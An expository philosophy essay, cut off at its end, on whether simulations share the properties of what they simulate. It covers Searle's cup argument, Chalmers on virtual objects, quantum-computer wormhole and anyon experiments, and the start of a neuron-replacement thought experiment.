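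We can't fix this by giving the twin an extra force, because exclusion restricts which joint states are possible. It applies only when the two particles are of the same kind, so a full substitute for an electron must be an electron.

A robot can pick up the cup because the real electrons in its rubber fingertip exclude the electrons in the cup, just as the electrons in a human finger do. The robot doesn't need to imitate this interaction where it touches the cup, because the interaction physically happens there.

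Physicists sometimes simulate electrons with particles that themselves obey the exclusion principle. In one kind of experiment, they use laser light to hold lithium-6 atoms in a regular pattern, and the atoms hop between sites as electrons do in a crystal. These atoms are useful for studying metals, but each is about 11,000 times as heavy as an electron and has no overall charge, so they could not replace the electrons in a piece of copper.

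### Computing or duplicating

The defender of the cup argument faces a dilemma. A machine that computes the particles may be a simulation, but the computed particles exert no forces on the cup. A machine that replaces the particles with perfect substitutes exerts the right forces, but it is a second hand rather than a simulation of one. Because Searle allowed for duplicates from the start, he can accept this second hand without changing his view of programs.

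A defender could avoid the dilemma by computing the particles inside the hand and using a motor to push the cup, as in the hybrid building tests. But the machine would then preserve only the pattern of the interactions inside the hand and a few of their effects outside it, rather than the interactions of every particle. Someone would also have to choose which effects to reproduce.

### Is an electron whatever does an electron's job?

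A functionalist might apply the doorstop idea to particles and say that an electron is whatever plays the electron's role. In *Functionalism Fit for Physics*, Knox and Wallace (2023) use the example of a liquid to distinguish two ways of understanding such a claim.

Physicists describe the flow of liquids with the Navier–Stokes equation, which includes a number for viscosity, or how thick the liquid is. According to what Knox and Wallace call *causal-role functionalism*, "viscosity" refers to some feature of the molecules that plays the role the equation describes. The claim that such a feature exists is a scientific hypothesis, and it could be wrong even if the equation always worked. According to *constitutive functionalism*, a substance has a certain viscosity simply because the equation describes its behaviour when we put in that number. Nothing else has to be true of the molecules, though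 we may still want to know why they make the equation work.

Knox and Wallace prefer the constitutive view. Physicists can derive the equation from the motion of molecules, but the averages and approximations they use don't identify any one thing as the viscosity. If a role always needed something definite to fill it, water would be a "zombie" liquid that acted like a liquid without being one. Knox and Wallace expect the same difficulty with particles, because it is just as hard to find something in quantum field theory that fills the role that defines a particle.

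On either view, a perfect substitute for an electron is an electron, because it plays the whole role and the equations for electrons describe it correctly. If physicists discovered that electrons consist of tiny vibrating strings, they would not conclude that there are no electrons. So functionalism about particles supports the claim that a machine made with perfect substitutes for a hand's particles would be a real hand. It doesn't show that the machine would be a simulation in any sense that an ordinary hand isn't.

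A defender could also appeal to the constitutive view, on which an electron is whatever the right equations describe. If the numbers in a laptop change according to those equations, perhaps the computed electrons are real. But the equations also predict how an electron affects other electrons nearby, including those in a cup beside the laptop. If the laptop contained the extra charges that its program describes, they would push and pull on the cup, and they don't. The defender can reply that only interactions among the computed particles should count. Even if those interactions were enough to make the particles real, particles that interact only with each other would have no effect on the cup.

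### A steel wing

Something can play a role under some conditions and not others. Knox and Wallace's example is oobleck, a mixture of starch and water that drips off a spoon like a liquid but acts like a solid when you hit it. Substitutes much coarser than particles work similarly, because they only have to produce a chosen effect under suitable conditions.

A steel wing, for example, can replace a bird's wing without copying any of its particles. The lift on a wing is

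L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the wing's speed, S is its area, and C is a number that depends mainly on its shape and its angle to the air. With an air density of 1.2 kg per cubic metre, a speed of 10 metres per second, an area of 0.1 square metres and C = 1, the lift is 6 newtons, enough to hold up a bird of about 0.6 kg. The formula doesn't mention feathers, bone or steel. If a rigid steel wing has the same shape and moves through the air in the same way, it really produces the same lift.

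Using steel still matters for other reasons. A steel bird that weighed six times as much would need six times the lift, so it would have to fly about 2.4 times as fast. A steel wing also doesn't heal, and it doesn't burn as a wooden one would, because burning depends on chemistry, which copying the shape doesn't reproduce.

An artificial wing produces real lift without duplicating a bird's wing. The choice between merely computing an effect and duplicating the original therefore applies only to machines that are supposed to copy everything. But the wing's designer had to know that lift was the effect to preserve and what lift depends on, and nobody has a formula that specifies the equivalent for a mind.

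## Is a cup lifted inside the simulation?

So far, every machine has had to lift a physical cup on a desk. A defender of the cup argument could object that the relevant cup is the simulated one. They would say that the simulated hand lifts the simulated cup, just as a simulated storm wets simulated people, and that we miss these effects only because we are outside the computer.

### A hurricane in the coffeehouse

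In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagines a conversation among three students. Chris, a physics student, argues that a computer simulating a hurricane doesn't contain one, because no 200-mile-an-hour wind tears up its memory and no rain floods the machine room. Sandy, a philosophy student, answers that a detailed enough program could include people on the ground, who would experience the wind and rain as we do, so the hurricane would be genuine to them.

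Chris insists that it still wouldn't be wet. Sandy says that Chris is looking at the wrong level. Someone wearing "computational glasses", who knows how to decode the memory, would see the devastation as broken links between pieces of data and drastic changes in the values of variables. Chris complains that with the right glasses anything could count as a hurricane. Sandy cheerfully agrees, because we recognise hurricanes by their effects and there is no "hurricane soul" in the eye of the storm to check for instead.

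Sandy shouldn't have agreed so quickly. If any glasses will do, the logbook that made a rock count as a spring could also make it count as a hurricane. But a defender can use Chalmers's requirements and accept only glasses that also give the right answer about what would have happened if, say, the sea had been colder.

Sandy's other example is a radio amateur who exchanges Morse code with a stranger. The amateur talks about "the person at the other end" after decoding only buzzes. Pat, a biology student, points out that a real person somewhere, perhaps in Fiji, is sending the code. Decoding the computer's memory doesn't lead to a storm anywhere. Pat compares the simulated hurricane to a shadow with no object casting it.

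Sandy admits that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane, but soon reconsiders, noting that scientists often stretch words, as when astronomers speak of starquakes on neutron stars. Chris suspects that Sandy is stretching the word "be". Sandy then asks why we shouldn't call a simulation of every atom in a hurricane a hurricane, since it would share all of the hurricane's abstract structure. Pat replies that Sandy had just given up this claim, and Sandy turns to thinking, which is more abstract than weather.

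The reply that a simulated storm wets simulated people assumes what Searle's opponents wanted to show, that a program can have a mind. If no program has a mind, the simulation of Sandy still alters data, but nobody in it feels wet.

### Is physics only a pattern?

Sandy never explains why sharing a structure should be enough, but Chalmers offers an explanation in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*. He argues that you would have hands even if an evil demon or a computer were producing all your experiences. He is answering the sceptic who says that this possibility means you can't know you have hands.

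His argument depends on what physical words mean. Objects with more mass are harder to accelerate, gravity pulls on them more strongly, and they feel heavier when we pick them up. According to Chalmers, "mass" just means whatever property plays this role. We can therefore take a theory T that uses the word and remove the word from it, with a method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey:

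T(mass) becomes ∃φ T(φ)

The new version reads "there is some property φ such that", followed by everything the theory said about mass. After the same treatment of charge, distance and time, only a pattern remains. The theory now says that certain properties exist and that causes and laws connect them to each other and to our experiences in a particular way. Chalmers calls a claim of this kind *structural*, and he argues as follows:

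1. Every claim about physical things is equivalent to a structural claim.
2. If a structural claim is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world.
3. So if a claim about physical things is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in the simulation.

He limits the argument to positive claims, such as "there is a cup on the desk". A claim that nothing else exists might be true in the ordinary world but false in the simulation, because the computer running the simulation also exists.

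The pattern has to include causes. In the 1920s, the mathematician Max Newman noticed that a purely mathematical description fits any world with enough things in it, since we can always group the things to suit the description. The rock raises much the same problem. Chalmers therefore also requires the properties to be fairly natural and to have the right effects on each other.

Chalmers supports the second premise by describing how simulations work. Each physical object corresponds to a data structure, each property corresponds to a value in that structure, and one value affects another wherever the real properties would. A critic can object that the central processor carries out every step, so the simulated hand never acts directly on the simulated cup, and that a programmer could switch the simulation off. Chalmers accepts both points but doesn't think they matter. He argues that if we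 discovered that a god carries out every collision in our own world and could stop at any time, we wouldn't conclude that nothing has mass.

### Why virtual mass isn't mass

Even if this argument works, a perfect simulation of a skyscraper doesn't seem to be a skyscraper. Chalmers considers the Empire State Building, whose mass he gives as 331 million kilograms. A computer could simulate it in circuitry weighing a few grams, and nothing in that circuitry has that mass.

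Chalmers's solution is to separate a role from the property that plays it. Heat, for example, is whatever causes certain sensations in us, which turned out to be the motion of molecules. If something else caused the same sensations on a distant planet, it would play the role of heat there, but it wouldn't be what we call heat. Likewise, "mass" refers to the property that plays the mass role for us. In the simulated skyscraper, a computational property plays that role, and Chalmers calls it *virtual mass*.

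Whether the hand in a complete simulation lifts a cup depends on whether the person asking has always lived in a simulation. If we have, as Bostrom suggests we might, then our cups have always been digital, and what we have always called lifting is changing data in the right way. If we haven't, the simulated cup has only virtual mass and gains only virtual height, so "the cup went up" is false of it in our sense of the words. Step 5 of the cup argument works only if the simulated lift is a real case of lifting as we use the word. Chalmers doesn't think it is, even though he goes further than almost anyone in defending the reality of virtual objects.

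Height raises another difficulty. When someone lifts a cup, it gets further from the desk, but a laptop running the simulation can keep the numbers for the cup's height and the desk's height in neighbouring memory cells throughout. Many people feel they know what "further" means and that it can't just be a role. Chalmers says this may be the best way to resist his argument. He answers that distance is whatever property usually changes continuously when things move, makes nearby things interact more strongly, and causes experiences of near and far. We may also have an idea of some more basic kind of space, but relativity and quantum mechanics give us reason to doubt that our world contains it. Some people are six feet tall regardless, so ordinary claims about height can't require that kind of space.

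That is a good answer to a sceptic who wonders what our own world is like, but it helps the defender of the cup argument less. Whatever distance turns out to be, a real cup rises 20 cm when someone lifts it that far off the desk, while nothing in the laptop rises 20 cm when the simulated cup is lifted.

### What happens in the laptop's memory

Suppose a program stores how hard each of two simulated fingers squeezes the 0.3 kg cup, and how high the cup is. As with the robot fingers, a grip of 2 newtons is too weak, so the hand goes up but the cup's height stays at 0. If you change the grip to 4 newtons and run the program again, the cup's height rises from 0 to 0.2.

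A laptop typically stores such a number as 64 bits. For a height of 0, all 64 bits are 0. For 0.2, in the usual format, 34 of them are 1. In the laptop's main memory, each bit is a high or low charge on a tiny capacitor, so the lift leaves 34 capacitors with a different charge. The energy involved is roughly 2 × 10^−13 joules, about three trillion times less than the 0.59 joules needed to lift a real cup, though the processor uses far more than that to calculate the new height. None of the capacitors moves upwards. A higher lift can change fewer of them, since only nine bits are 1 for a height of 0.25 metres.

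People who agree about all of this still disagree about whether anything was lifted. In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) defends *virtual digitalism*, the view that virtual objects are real digital objects. On this view, the virtual cup is a data structure, and its virtual height really rose from 0 to 0.2.

Ordinary software makes this seem less strange. In *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem*, Pollock (2005) concludes that windows and files are objects that play roles in the states of a running program. He sees no need for a parallel "virtual" world to put them in. A window can't be the pattern of light on the monitor, because you can switch the monitor off and go on typing into the window, and you can show one window on two monitors at once. Similarly, the cup in our program would still have a height if nobody were looking at the screen.

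*Virtual fictionalism* is the opposing view that virtual objects are fictional. On this view, the capacitors are as real as the ink in a novel, but the cup is no more real than one that a character drinks from. A cup was lifted only in the story that the program helps us imagine. Juul (2019) supports this view in *Virtual Reality* by pointing out that virtual objects and games always implement only some features of their source material. Our cup has a weight and a height, but it can't chip and has no inside to put coffee in.

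Chalmers can accept this about our cup, which has far too little structure for his argument to apply. He also discusses simulations that model large objects in detail and small ones only roughly. He thinks that people who had always lived in such a simulation would be right about the desks around them but wrong about many things on the scale of atoms. A program certainly has to include more than two numbers before "there is a cup" is true, but it is harder to say how much more.

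A defender of digitalism also has a good reply to the comparison with novels. In the program, the grip affects the height, as anyone can check by setting the grip back to 2. The word "gripped" in a novel doesn't make the word "rose" appear on the next line, because the author chose both.

Fictionalists can agree that there are real causes here. If two children play with a matchbox that stands for a lorry and a bottle top that stands for a car, the matchbox can really knock the bottle top off the table, but no lorry has hit a car. The digitalist will reply that the bottle top is still a real object, and so is the data structure. The two sides agree about nearly everything that happened, and differ mainly over whether "the virtual cup" names the data structure or the cup we imagine with its help. Perhaps for this reason, Chalmers paid special attention to what digital objects and data structures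 are when he answered Juul and other critics in *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020).

Champagne (2026), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, objects to the assumption that a perfect and permanent simulation would deserve to be called real. He argues that the virtual and the real would still differ even if nobody could tell them apart at a given moment.

### Does the simulated grip cause the simulated lift?

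Harnad denies that there is causation inside a virtual world. He wrote in reply to a critic that virtual causal connections to a virtual world "are not causal connections at all". A real robot has causal connections to things outside its computer, such as the floor it stands on and the cups it picks up. The same computer can simulate a robot in the morning and a planetary system in the afternoon, but loading the second program doesn't connect the computer to any planets.

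Changing the charges that store the grip changes the charges that store the height, so it would be wrong to say that nothing in the computer causes anything else. He can accept this, because he agrees that computers are physical devices, and still say that no gripping or lifting took place. The same two numbers could represent a payment and the height of a car-park barrier that goes up once the payment is large enough.

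In Hofstadter's dialogue, Sandy objects to the claim that a computer "only" does something simpler. By that reasoning, a cash register can't calculate because it only turns its gears, and it can't turn its gears because it only obeys the laws of physics. There would be no hurricanes either, since they are only moving air. Sandy's argument shows that the charges in the laptop may also amount to something on a higher level, but it doesn't show that they amount to lifting a cup. Moving air counts as a hurricane partly because it flattens houses, and the charges can't flatten a house outside the laptop.

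The car-park barrier is less of a problem for a richer simulation, in which the cup can also spill, cool down and break. But two different things can share a structure exactly, as Reichert's spring and pendulum do. Chalmers's account offers another way to settle what the data are about, but only if someone inside the simulation has experiences. If that person had lived there all their life, "cup" in their language would refer to whatever regularly caused their experiences of cups, so nobody outside would have to interpret the data.

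### Is anyone there to get wet?

In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that there would be many such simulations. He is responding to Chalmers's book *Reality+*, and reports that Chalmers puts the probability that we are in some such scenario at about 25%. Godfrey-Smith doesn't take the possibility seriously. He can't see why anyone would build so many simulations, for research or for fun. Simulations that kept living bodies connected to computers would also be expensive, because someone would have to feed the bodies. Only people made entirely of software would be cheap enough to be numerous, and he doubts that software could have experiences like ours.

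Godfrey-Smith's reason is that representing a process differs from realising it, though people call both "simulating". A computer can *represent* a process by writing values to a grid of memory addresses very quickly. To *realise* the process, it would need to contain a version of it, perhaps in a different material, whose parts are related to each other in the right way. Relations that merely map onto the original ones are not enough. He is thinking of the large-scale electrical rhythms in brains that he suspects matter for experience. He grants that he can't prove this, and he sets aside the question of whether virtual tables are real.

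If he is right, Sandy's program represents rain falling on represented people, but nobody feels the rain. A defender can answer that the computer does more than store values, because some of its states cause others. The defender can then ask which causal relations are of "the right kind". Godfrey-Smith doesn't give a full answer, but he expects it to include exact timing and other physical details of the brain.

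Chalmers's argument about hands and mass doesn't fill this gap and isn't meant to. He stipulates that the person at the centre of each scenario has the same experiences as someone in an ordinary world. He says there is no guarantee that anyone else in the simulation experiences anything, because a guarantee would require functionalist assumptions about the mind that he prefers not to make there. The person at the centre might even be an ordinary brain in a vat that receives its inputs from a computer. In that case the simulated rain does produce a real sensation, but only through electrodes, which are transducers.

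### From the virtual cup to the desk

Even if the digitalists are right that the virtual cup is real, and that the people in the program feel its weight and get drenched by the storm, the cup on the desk doesn't move, because all of these effects are changes inside the host machine. Likewise, turning the laptop upside down doesn't spill the simulated coffee unless the program uses a tilt sensor in the laptop.

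Pollock is right that virtual objects can interact with the physical world. A word processor puts text on a screen, prints pages and plays sounds, but it needs a monitor, a printer and a loudspeaker to do so. Likewise, even if a simulated hand really grips a virtual cup, it needs a motor to lift a physical cup on a desk. Pollock's reply therefore gives no reason to think that a simulation can move physical objects by itself.

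## Which properties does a simulation share with the thing simulated?

A simulated hand needs a motor to lift a cup, but some simulated things do their usual job without one. Suppose a laptop simulates the circuits of an old eight-digit pocket calculator. If you enter 1 ÷ 3 × 3, it displays 0.9999999 because, like the original, it drops the digits that don't fit. The laptop has really done the calculation, and you could use the answer on your tax return. Likewise, a program that simulates a particular grandmaster's choice of moves is playing chess, and a person who resigns against it has lost a game.

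A program can simulate how stomach acid and enzymes break down the protein in a boiled egg, but it can't digest a real egg. A simulated planet doesn't pull on real moons either. Like the PC with its two simulated spheres, a 2 kg laptop has the same gravitational pull whatever it is simulating, and accelerates anything a metre away by about 10^−10 metres per second squared.

### Organisational invariants

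Chalmers argues that a simulation can share a thing's causal topology, the pattern of interaction among its parts, without sharing its material or surroundings. The simulation will then also share the thing's organisational invariants, the properties that depend only on that pattern.

Most properties depend on more than the pattern of interaction among a thing's parts. If you move a plane from the sky to the ground without changing how its parts interact, it stops flying, because flying requires height. If you gradually replace the parts involved in digestion with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, they eventually stop breaking down food. Chalmers also gives the example of a tube of toothpaste, which would no longer be one if you replaced the toothpaste with peanut butter, even if the causal pattern stayed the same.

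On this account, the simulated calculator calculates because calculating is an organisational invariant, a property that depends only on a system's causal organisation. Digestion also requires particular chemicals, so the simulated stomach doesn't digest.

### Does the label explain the difference?

The claim that "calculating is an organisational invariant" would be empty if it meant only that anything organised like a calculator calculates. It would be like the medical student's explanation, in a play by Molière, that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is only another name for the power to make people sleep.

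Chalmers's account explains the failures well, because it identifies what is missing, such as height or the right chemistry. To explain the successes, we also need a reason to think that nothing is missing. For a calculator, the reason is that its results are already in code. An electronic calculator stores 7 as a pattern of voltages. A laptop simulating the calculator stores numbers that represent those voltages, so decoding the laptop's memory twice gives you 7, which is all the original provided. A stomach breaks the protein in an egg into smaller molecules, which aren't a code for anything. Decoding the simulated stomach gives you a description of those molecules, and further decoding won't produce anything your body can use.

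Chess, like calculation, doesn't depend on a particular material. People can play with ivory pieces or bottle tops, or by writing their moves on postcards, so a simulated player's move is a real move once the opponent can read it.

The simulation still has to include the relevant structure. A removal firm's program might simulate an office in which the calculator is a 100-gram box. That is enough to work out how many boxes fit in the van, but the simulated calculator can't add. Speed can matter too, and a causal pattern doesn't specify it. A simulated grandmaster that takes an hour over each move can play chess by post, but it will lose every game with a limit of five minutes per player.

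The label "organisational invariant" also covers properties that require a simulation to copy very different amounts of the target's internal structure. A giant table with a reply to every position would play chess, even though its internal workings are nothing like a grandmaster's. Similarly, a machine that looks up 12 × 12 in a table multiplies, but it doesn't do long multiplication, which requires certain intermediate steps. Long multiplication therefore carries over too, but only to simulations that go through those steps.

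Calculators and stomachs are easy because nearly everyone agrees about what calculation and digestion require. Two recent experiments on quantum computers are harder.

### A wormhole on nine qubits

A *wormhole* is a hypothetical tunnel connecting distant parts of space. In *Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor* (2022), Jafferis, Zlokapa and colleagues reported observing wormhole dynamics on Google's Sycamore chip.

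Their claim relies on *holographic duality*, the idea that some quantum systems without gravity are mathematically equivalent to systems with gravity in a space with one more dimension. If the two descriptions are equivalent, physicists can study gravity by studying the quantum system. They used the Sachdev–Ye–Kitaev (SYK) model, in which particles called Majorana fermions interact in groups of four, with random strengths. Two suitably entangled copies of a large SYK model correspond to two black holes joined by a wormhole.

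Ordinarily, nothing can get through such a wormhole. The experiment was based on a procedure that should let a qubit through:

1. Insert the qubit into the left-hand copy, where the interactions spread its information among the fermions.
2. Briefly connect the two copies. In the gravitational description, a connection with a negative sign sends negative energy into the wormhole and lets the qubit cross. With a positive sign, the qubit falls into the black hole's singularity.
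3. Check whether the information appears in the right-hand copy.

Even a small SYK model was too complicated for the chip, since ten fermions form 210 groups of four. The team therefore used machine learning to find a simpler model that passed on information in much the same way, with only seven fermions and five groups in each copy. The circuit used nine qubits and 164 operations on pairs of qubits. The median error was 0.3% per operation. If every operation had that error rate, about 61% of runs would complete all 164 without an error.

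The team measured the *mutual information* between the output qubit and a reference qubit that was entangled with the input. This quantity is zero if no information gets through. More information arrived when the connection had a negative sign, as the wormhole description predicts. The effect was weak, and it was no longer visible in simulations with errors 1.5 times as large.

The paper also describes other signs of a wormhole, such as a delay when a second qubit crosses in the opposite direction. These came from a mathematical analysis of the simplified model, not from measurements on the chip. An ordinary computer could also have predicted the chip's results, because the state of nine qubits has only 512 amplitudes. Jafferis and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment did not go beyond what classical computers can do.

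### Did the simplified model behave like the original?

Kobrin, Schuster and Yao (2023), in *Comment on "Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor"*, argued that the simplified model lacked important features of the SYK model. When something falls into a black hole, it doesn't come back out. Correspondingly, a disturbance in the SYK model dies away as the system settles down, or *thermalises*. But in the simplified model, the signals from individual fermions die away and then return strongly.

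The original paper missed this because it plotted the average over all the fermions. Similarly, if you release several pendulums of different lengths together, their average position soon stays close to the middle, even though each pendulum is still swinging.

Kobrin and colleagues also tried sending information through fermions that the team hadn't used to train the model. In the SYK model, the information arrives in a single peak whichever pair of fermions you use. In the simplified model, the untrained pairs gave large oscillations that differed from pair to pair.

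Their third objection concerned *size winding*. In the simplified model, the inserted information spreads into combinations of one, three and five fermions. The quantum amplitude of each combination has an angle, called its phase. In size winding, this angle changes in proportion to the number of fermions. Connecting the two copies reverses the direction of the change, so the information gathers again on the other side. Jafferis and colleagues had treated perfect size winding as necessary for wormhole behaviour.

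Kobrin and colleagues found that perfect size winding was common in small models whose interactions all *commute*, meaning that the order in which they act makes no difference. The simplified model is one of these, and giving its interactions random strengths still produced very similar results. In the cases they examined, non-commuting models of the same size and larger commuting models did not show perfect size winding. It could therefore be a by-product of using such a small and simple model.

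In *Comment on "Comment on 'Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor'"* (2023), Jafferis, Zlokapa and colleagues replied that these objections were about "counterfactual scenarios" outside the experiment. The qubit crosses at a time of about 2.8 in the model's units, and the returning signals appear by about 10. They calculated that adding a sixth, non-commuting interaction reduced the returning signals but hardly affected the crossing. They also found that the untrained fermions did show size winding, but later, which would fit lighter particles that take longer to cross. Of 1,000 random commuting models, only 29% had size winding as good as theirs for the best two fermions, and 3% did for all the fermions.

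Weinstein (2023), in *The Neverending Story of the Eternal Wormhole and the Noisy Sycamore*, sided with the reply and considered the dispute a misunderstanding. But calling the objections counterfactual doesn't answer them well. Putnam's rock showed that a system can match a target's actual history without sharing its structure, so the model's behaviour at other times and with other fermions matters. The new calculations are a much better defence because they address those cases. Jafferis and colleagues also conceded that the model's behaviour can always be explained without gravity.

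### Was there a wormhole?

The qubits on the chip physically became entangled, and quantum information inserted in one place appeared in another. But no wormhole opened in the laboratory, and the researchers didn't say that one had. Google Research's *Making a Dual of a Traversable Wormhole with a Quantum Computer* (2022) describes the experiment as a simulation of the quantum theory without gravity. The corresponding wormhole would be in a simplified two-dimensional spacetime.

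The chip transferred information, but it was at best an approximate model of a wormhole. A supporter could argue that if the two descriptions are equivalent, a system that fits one also fits the other, so the wormhole is as real as the qubits. This argument is interesting for a large SYK model but unconvincing for seven fermions on each side, because the wormhole description strictly requires an arbitrarily large number of fermions. According to the project's page at Caltech, the gravitational behaviour becomes less well understood as the number falls. Even a perfect model would only carry quantum states between qubits, not objects such as cups.

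### Anyons made from ions

There is a stronger case that another quantum computer created what it was simulating. Swapping two electrons only changes the sign of their joint amplitude. Two-dimensional systems can also contain *anyons*, particle-like disturbances whose shared state can change when one moves around another. With *Abelian* anyons, such a loop changes only the phase, but with *non-Abelian* anyons it can also change an internal state, and the result can depend on the order of the loops.

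Anyons occur in systems with *topological order*, a pattern of entanglement that extends across the whole system. In *Non-Abelian Topological Order and Anyons on a Trapped-Ion Processor* (2023), Iqbal, Tantivasadakarn and colleagues produced such a pattern in 27 ytterbium ions on Quantinuum's H2 computer. They assigned each ion to a point on a flat lattice of stars and triangles and treated the lattice's opposite edges as joined, like the surface of a doughnut.

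The desired state must satisfy one condition for each of the nine stars and 18 triangles. The team used lasers to entangle the ions with helper ions, then measured the helpers to find which star conditions had failed, and corrected those. The resulting state matched the ideal one with a fidelity of at least 98.4% per ion, or at least 65% for all 27 together.

Breaking a triangle condition creates a non-Abelian anyon. These anyons come in pairs, which the team labelled red, green and blue. A pair normally disappears when its two anyons recombine. But after the team moved a green anyon around a blue one, the green and blue pairs each left something behind when they recombined.

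In another test, the team moved three pairs so that their paths through space and time formed *Borromean rings*, three rings that hold together even though no two are linked, so removing any one frees the other two. Abelian anyons respond only to links between pairs, so they would give a phase of zero. The predicted phase for the non-Abelian anyons was π, and the team measured 1.02π ± 0.02π. Leaving out the red or the green anyons reduced the phase to 0.00π or 0.07π.

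Iqbal and colleagues wrote that these experiments "go beyond merely simulating" non-Abelian order. They argued that topological order is a pattern of entanglement, and that the ions were physically entangled in that pattern. Electrons in a solid material might have the same pattern, but the definition does not require electrons.

A laptop could also have calculated all of this and correctly predicted the phase of π. The state of 27 qubits has about 134 million amplitudes, which fit in roughly 2 gigabytes of memory. But the laptop's memory cells are not entangled in that pattern, so it only represents the topological order that the ions actually have. Topological order doesn't depend on one particular material, but it requires parts that can become entangled, so an ordinary computer can't acquire it by running the right program.

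The physicist Frank Wilczek, who named anyons, accepted the result. "This has been a target, and now it's hit," he told Quanta Magazine (2023).

### What a doubter can say

H2 stores its ions in a ring and moves them around to bring pairs together, so the two-dimensional lattice exists only in how the researchers assigned the ions to its points. This matters because topological order depends on which parts count as neighbours. Iqbal and colleagues say that all their operations acted on ions that were close together on the lattice, and that these operations caused the main errors. The lattice therefore describes which ions affected each other.

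That answer is convincing if neighbours are just ions that interact directly, but it would be less so if a stray magnetic field disturbed one part of the ring, because the affected ions might be far apart on the lattice.

A more serious doubt is that no forces in H2 keep the ions in this state. In a suitable solid, creating an anyon would take energy, so the material would tend to stay in its ordered state at low temperatures. In H2, lasers put the ions into the right state, and errors gradually destroy it. The experiment was short enough to need no protection, and Iqbal and colleagues suggest that future versions could repeatedly check the conditions and repair any that fail.

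The physicist Maissam Barkeshli told Science News, in *Quantum computers braided 'anyons,' long-sought quasiparticles with memory*, that braiding anyons on a quantum computer is like "synthetically creating the state for a fleeting moment", and that the result lacks some properties of anyons in a solid. The result is a bit like an arch of bricks held up by several people, which has the real shape of an arch but would fall if everyone let go.

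*anyons simulation and real systems* (2023), a post on a physics blog, discusses whether a quantum simulation of non-Abelian anyons "counts". It counts if physicists were looking for the pattern of entanglement and the effects of moving anyons around each other. But some physicists have been trying to make materials that, as Scientific American puts it, "naturally contain" these anyons, and the simulation, which uses ions, doesn't achieve that.

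For computing, the pattern may be most of what matters. Harvard University's *Universal Gates from Braiding and Fusing Anyons on Quantum Hardware* (2026) describes a later experiment with 54 qubits on H2. The researchers stored information in non-Abelian anyons and showed that moving them around each other and merging them provides all the operations a quantum computer needs. The anyons can therefore be used for computing, as people wanted, although they lack the natural protection against errors that a solid might offer.

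### Sharing a behaviour without sharing the details

Some systems behave alike even though their parts have little in common. Above 31°C, carbon dioxide no longer has separate liquid and gas forms. As it warms towards this critical temperature, the liquid and the gas become more similar, and the difference between their densities is approximately proportional to

(1 − T/T_c)^0.326

where T is the temperature and T_c is the critical temperature, both measured from absolute zero. When the carbon dioxide gets ten times closer to the critical temperature, the difference in density falls by a factor of about 2.1. Magnets whose atoms can point in only two directions lose their magnetism according to the same formula, with the same exponent. So does the *Ising model*, a three-dimensional grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours.

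Physicists say these systems belong to the same *universality class*. Near the critical temperature, patches of similar density or magnetism become much larger than single atoms, so most atomic details stop affecting the exponent, which then depends on only a few features, such as the number of dimensions.

A laptop can simulate the Ising model with one bit for each arrow. As the program raises the simulated temperature, the imbalance between 1s and 0s shrinks according to the formula. The bits share this behaviour with a real magnet, but they can't attract a paper clip as the magnet can.

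*What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* discusses a 2014 argument by the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, who used this idea to explain why very simple models can work. One of their examples is a model of a fluid on a grid with far fewer points than the fluid has particles. They argue that the model succeeds because it shares a few essential features with the fluid, such as each part affecting only nearby parts. On their view, the model belongs to the same universality class as the fluid and is itself a case of the behaviour it models.

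A grid in a laptop's memory can flow if "flow" means a pattern, such as faster movement in the middle of a pipe than near its walls, but not if it means that liquid gets from one end of the pipe to the other.

The same paper considers whether this reasoning applies to cognition. Some engineered oil droplets move by themselves and follow chemical trails, much as bacteria swim towards food. The philosopher Patrick McGivern pointed out that, on Batterman and Rice's view, either the droplets are real cases of cognition or they are not useful as minimal models of it.

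*What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* avoids the dilemma by denying that cognitive behaviours form a universality class. It counts a behaviour as cognitive if it connects sensing with movement in a way that helps the system meet its needs. A bacterium does this when it compares the chemicals around it with those it detected earlier and changes how it swims. The paper finds no such process in the droplets. They are still useful because they show that a system can follow a trail without the internal processes that people expected it to need. (This is a modest sense of "cognition", which doesn't require consciousness.)

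### A test for any property

To find out whether a simulation has a property, we can state what the property requires, then check whether the host machine meets that requirement. Telling the time, for example, requires a display that starts at the right time and advances at the right rate. A laptop that simulates a correctly set pendulum clock in real time meets this requirement, so you could use it to catch a train. If the simulation runs at half speed, it doesn't tell the time, even if it represents every cog correctly.

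Which properties a simulation shares with the thing simulated can depend on what the simulation runs on. Food scientists build model stomachs out of containers and tubes, with real acid and enzymes, to study how people digest different foods. These models digest food because they break it down chemically, while a stomach simulated on a laptop digests nothing.

Sometimes the host has the property for a reason unrelated to what it simulates. A laptop that simulates an electric heater warms the room slightly, but it would also do so if it simulated a refrigerator. To check whether the simulation is responsible, we can change what it represents and see whether the effect changes too. Setting a simulated clock forward an hour moves the displayed time forward an hour, but turning down the simulated heater leaves the room about as warm as it was.

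This test works only if we can say what the property requires. Physicists disagree about anyons, but each side can say what they require. One side says anyons require only a pattern of entanglement, while the other says they also require a material that maintains it. There is no generally accepted account of what pain requires, so calling pain an organisational invariant would assume the answer that the test was meant to give.

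## Does the argument show that a simulated brain would have a mind?

Philosophers disagree about what pain requires, so we can't check whether a computer running a simulated brain meets the requirements. Some have tried to avoid this problem by imagining a person who is certainly conscious and whose brain is replaced bit by bit while their behaviour stays the same. They then ask when the experience could have stopped.

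### Fred and the homunculi

Zenon Pylyshyn discussed a replacement like this in 1980, the year Searle published the Chinese room argument. Tom Cuda (1985) aimed his version at people who, like Searle, think the mind is physical but reject functionalism because it implies that things like water pipes could have minds.

Cuda imagines a large supply of homunculi, tiny people who know a great deal about how brains work. Each has a device that can read the state of a neuron and change it. A patient called Fred agrees to a series of operations, which go roughly like this:

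1. Surgeons remove one neuron, and a homunculus takes its place.
2. The homunculus reads the neurons that used to send signals to the missing one, works out whether it would have fired, and affects the next neurons as it would have done.
3. The surgeons replace another neuron in the same way, and carry on until only homunculi are left.

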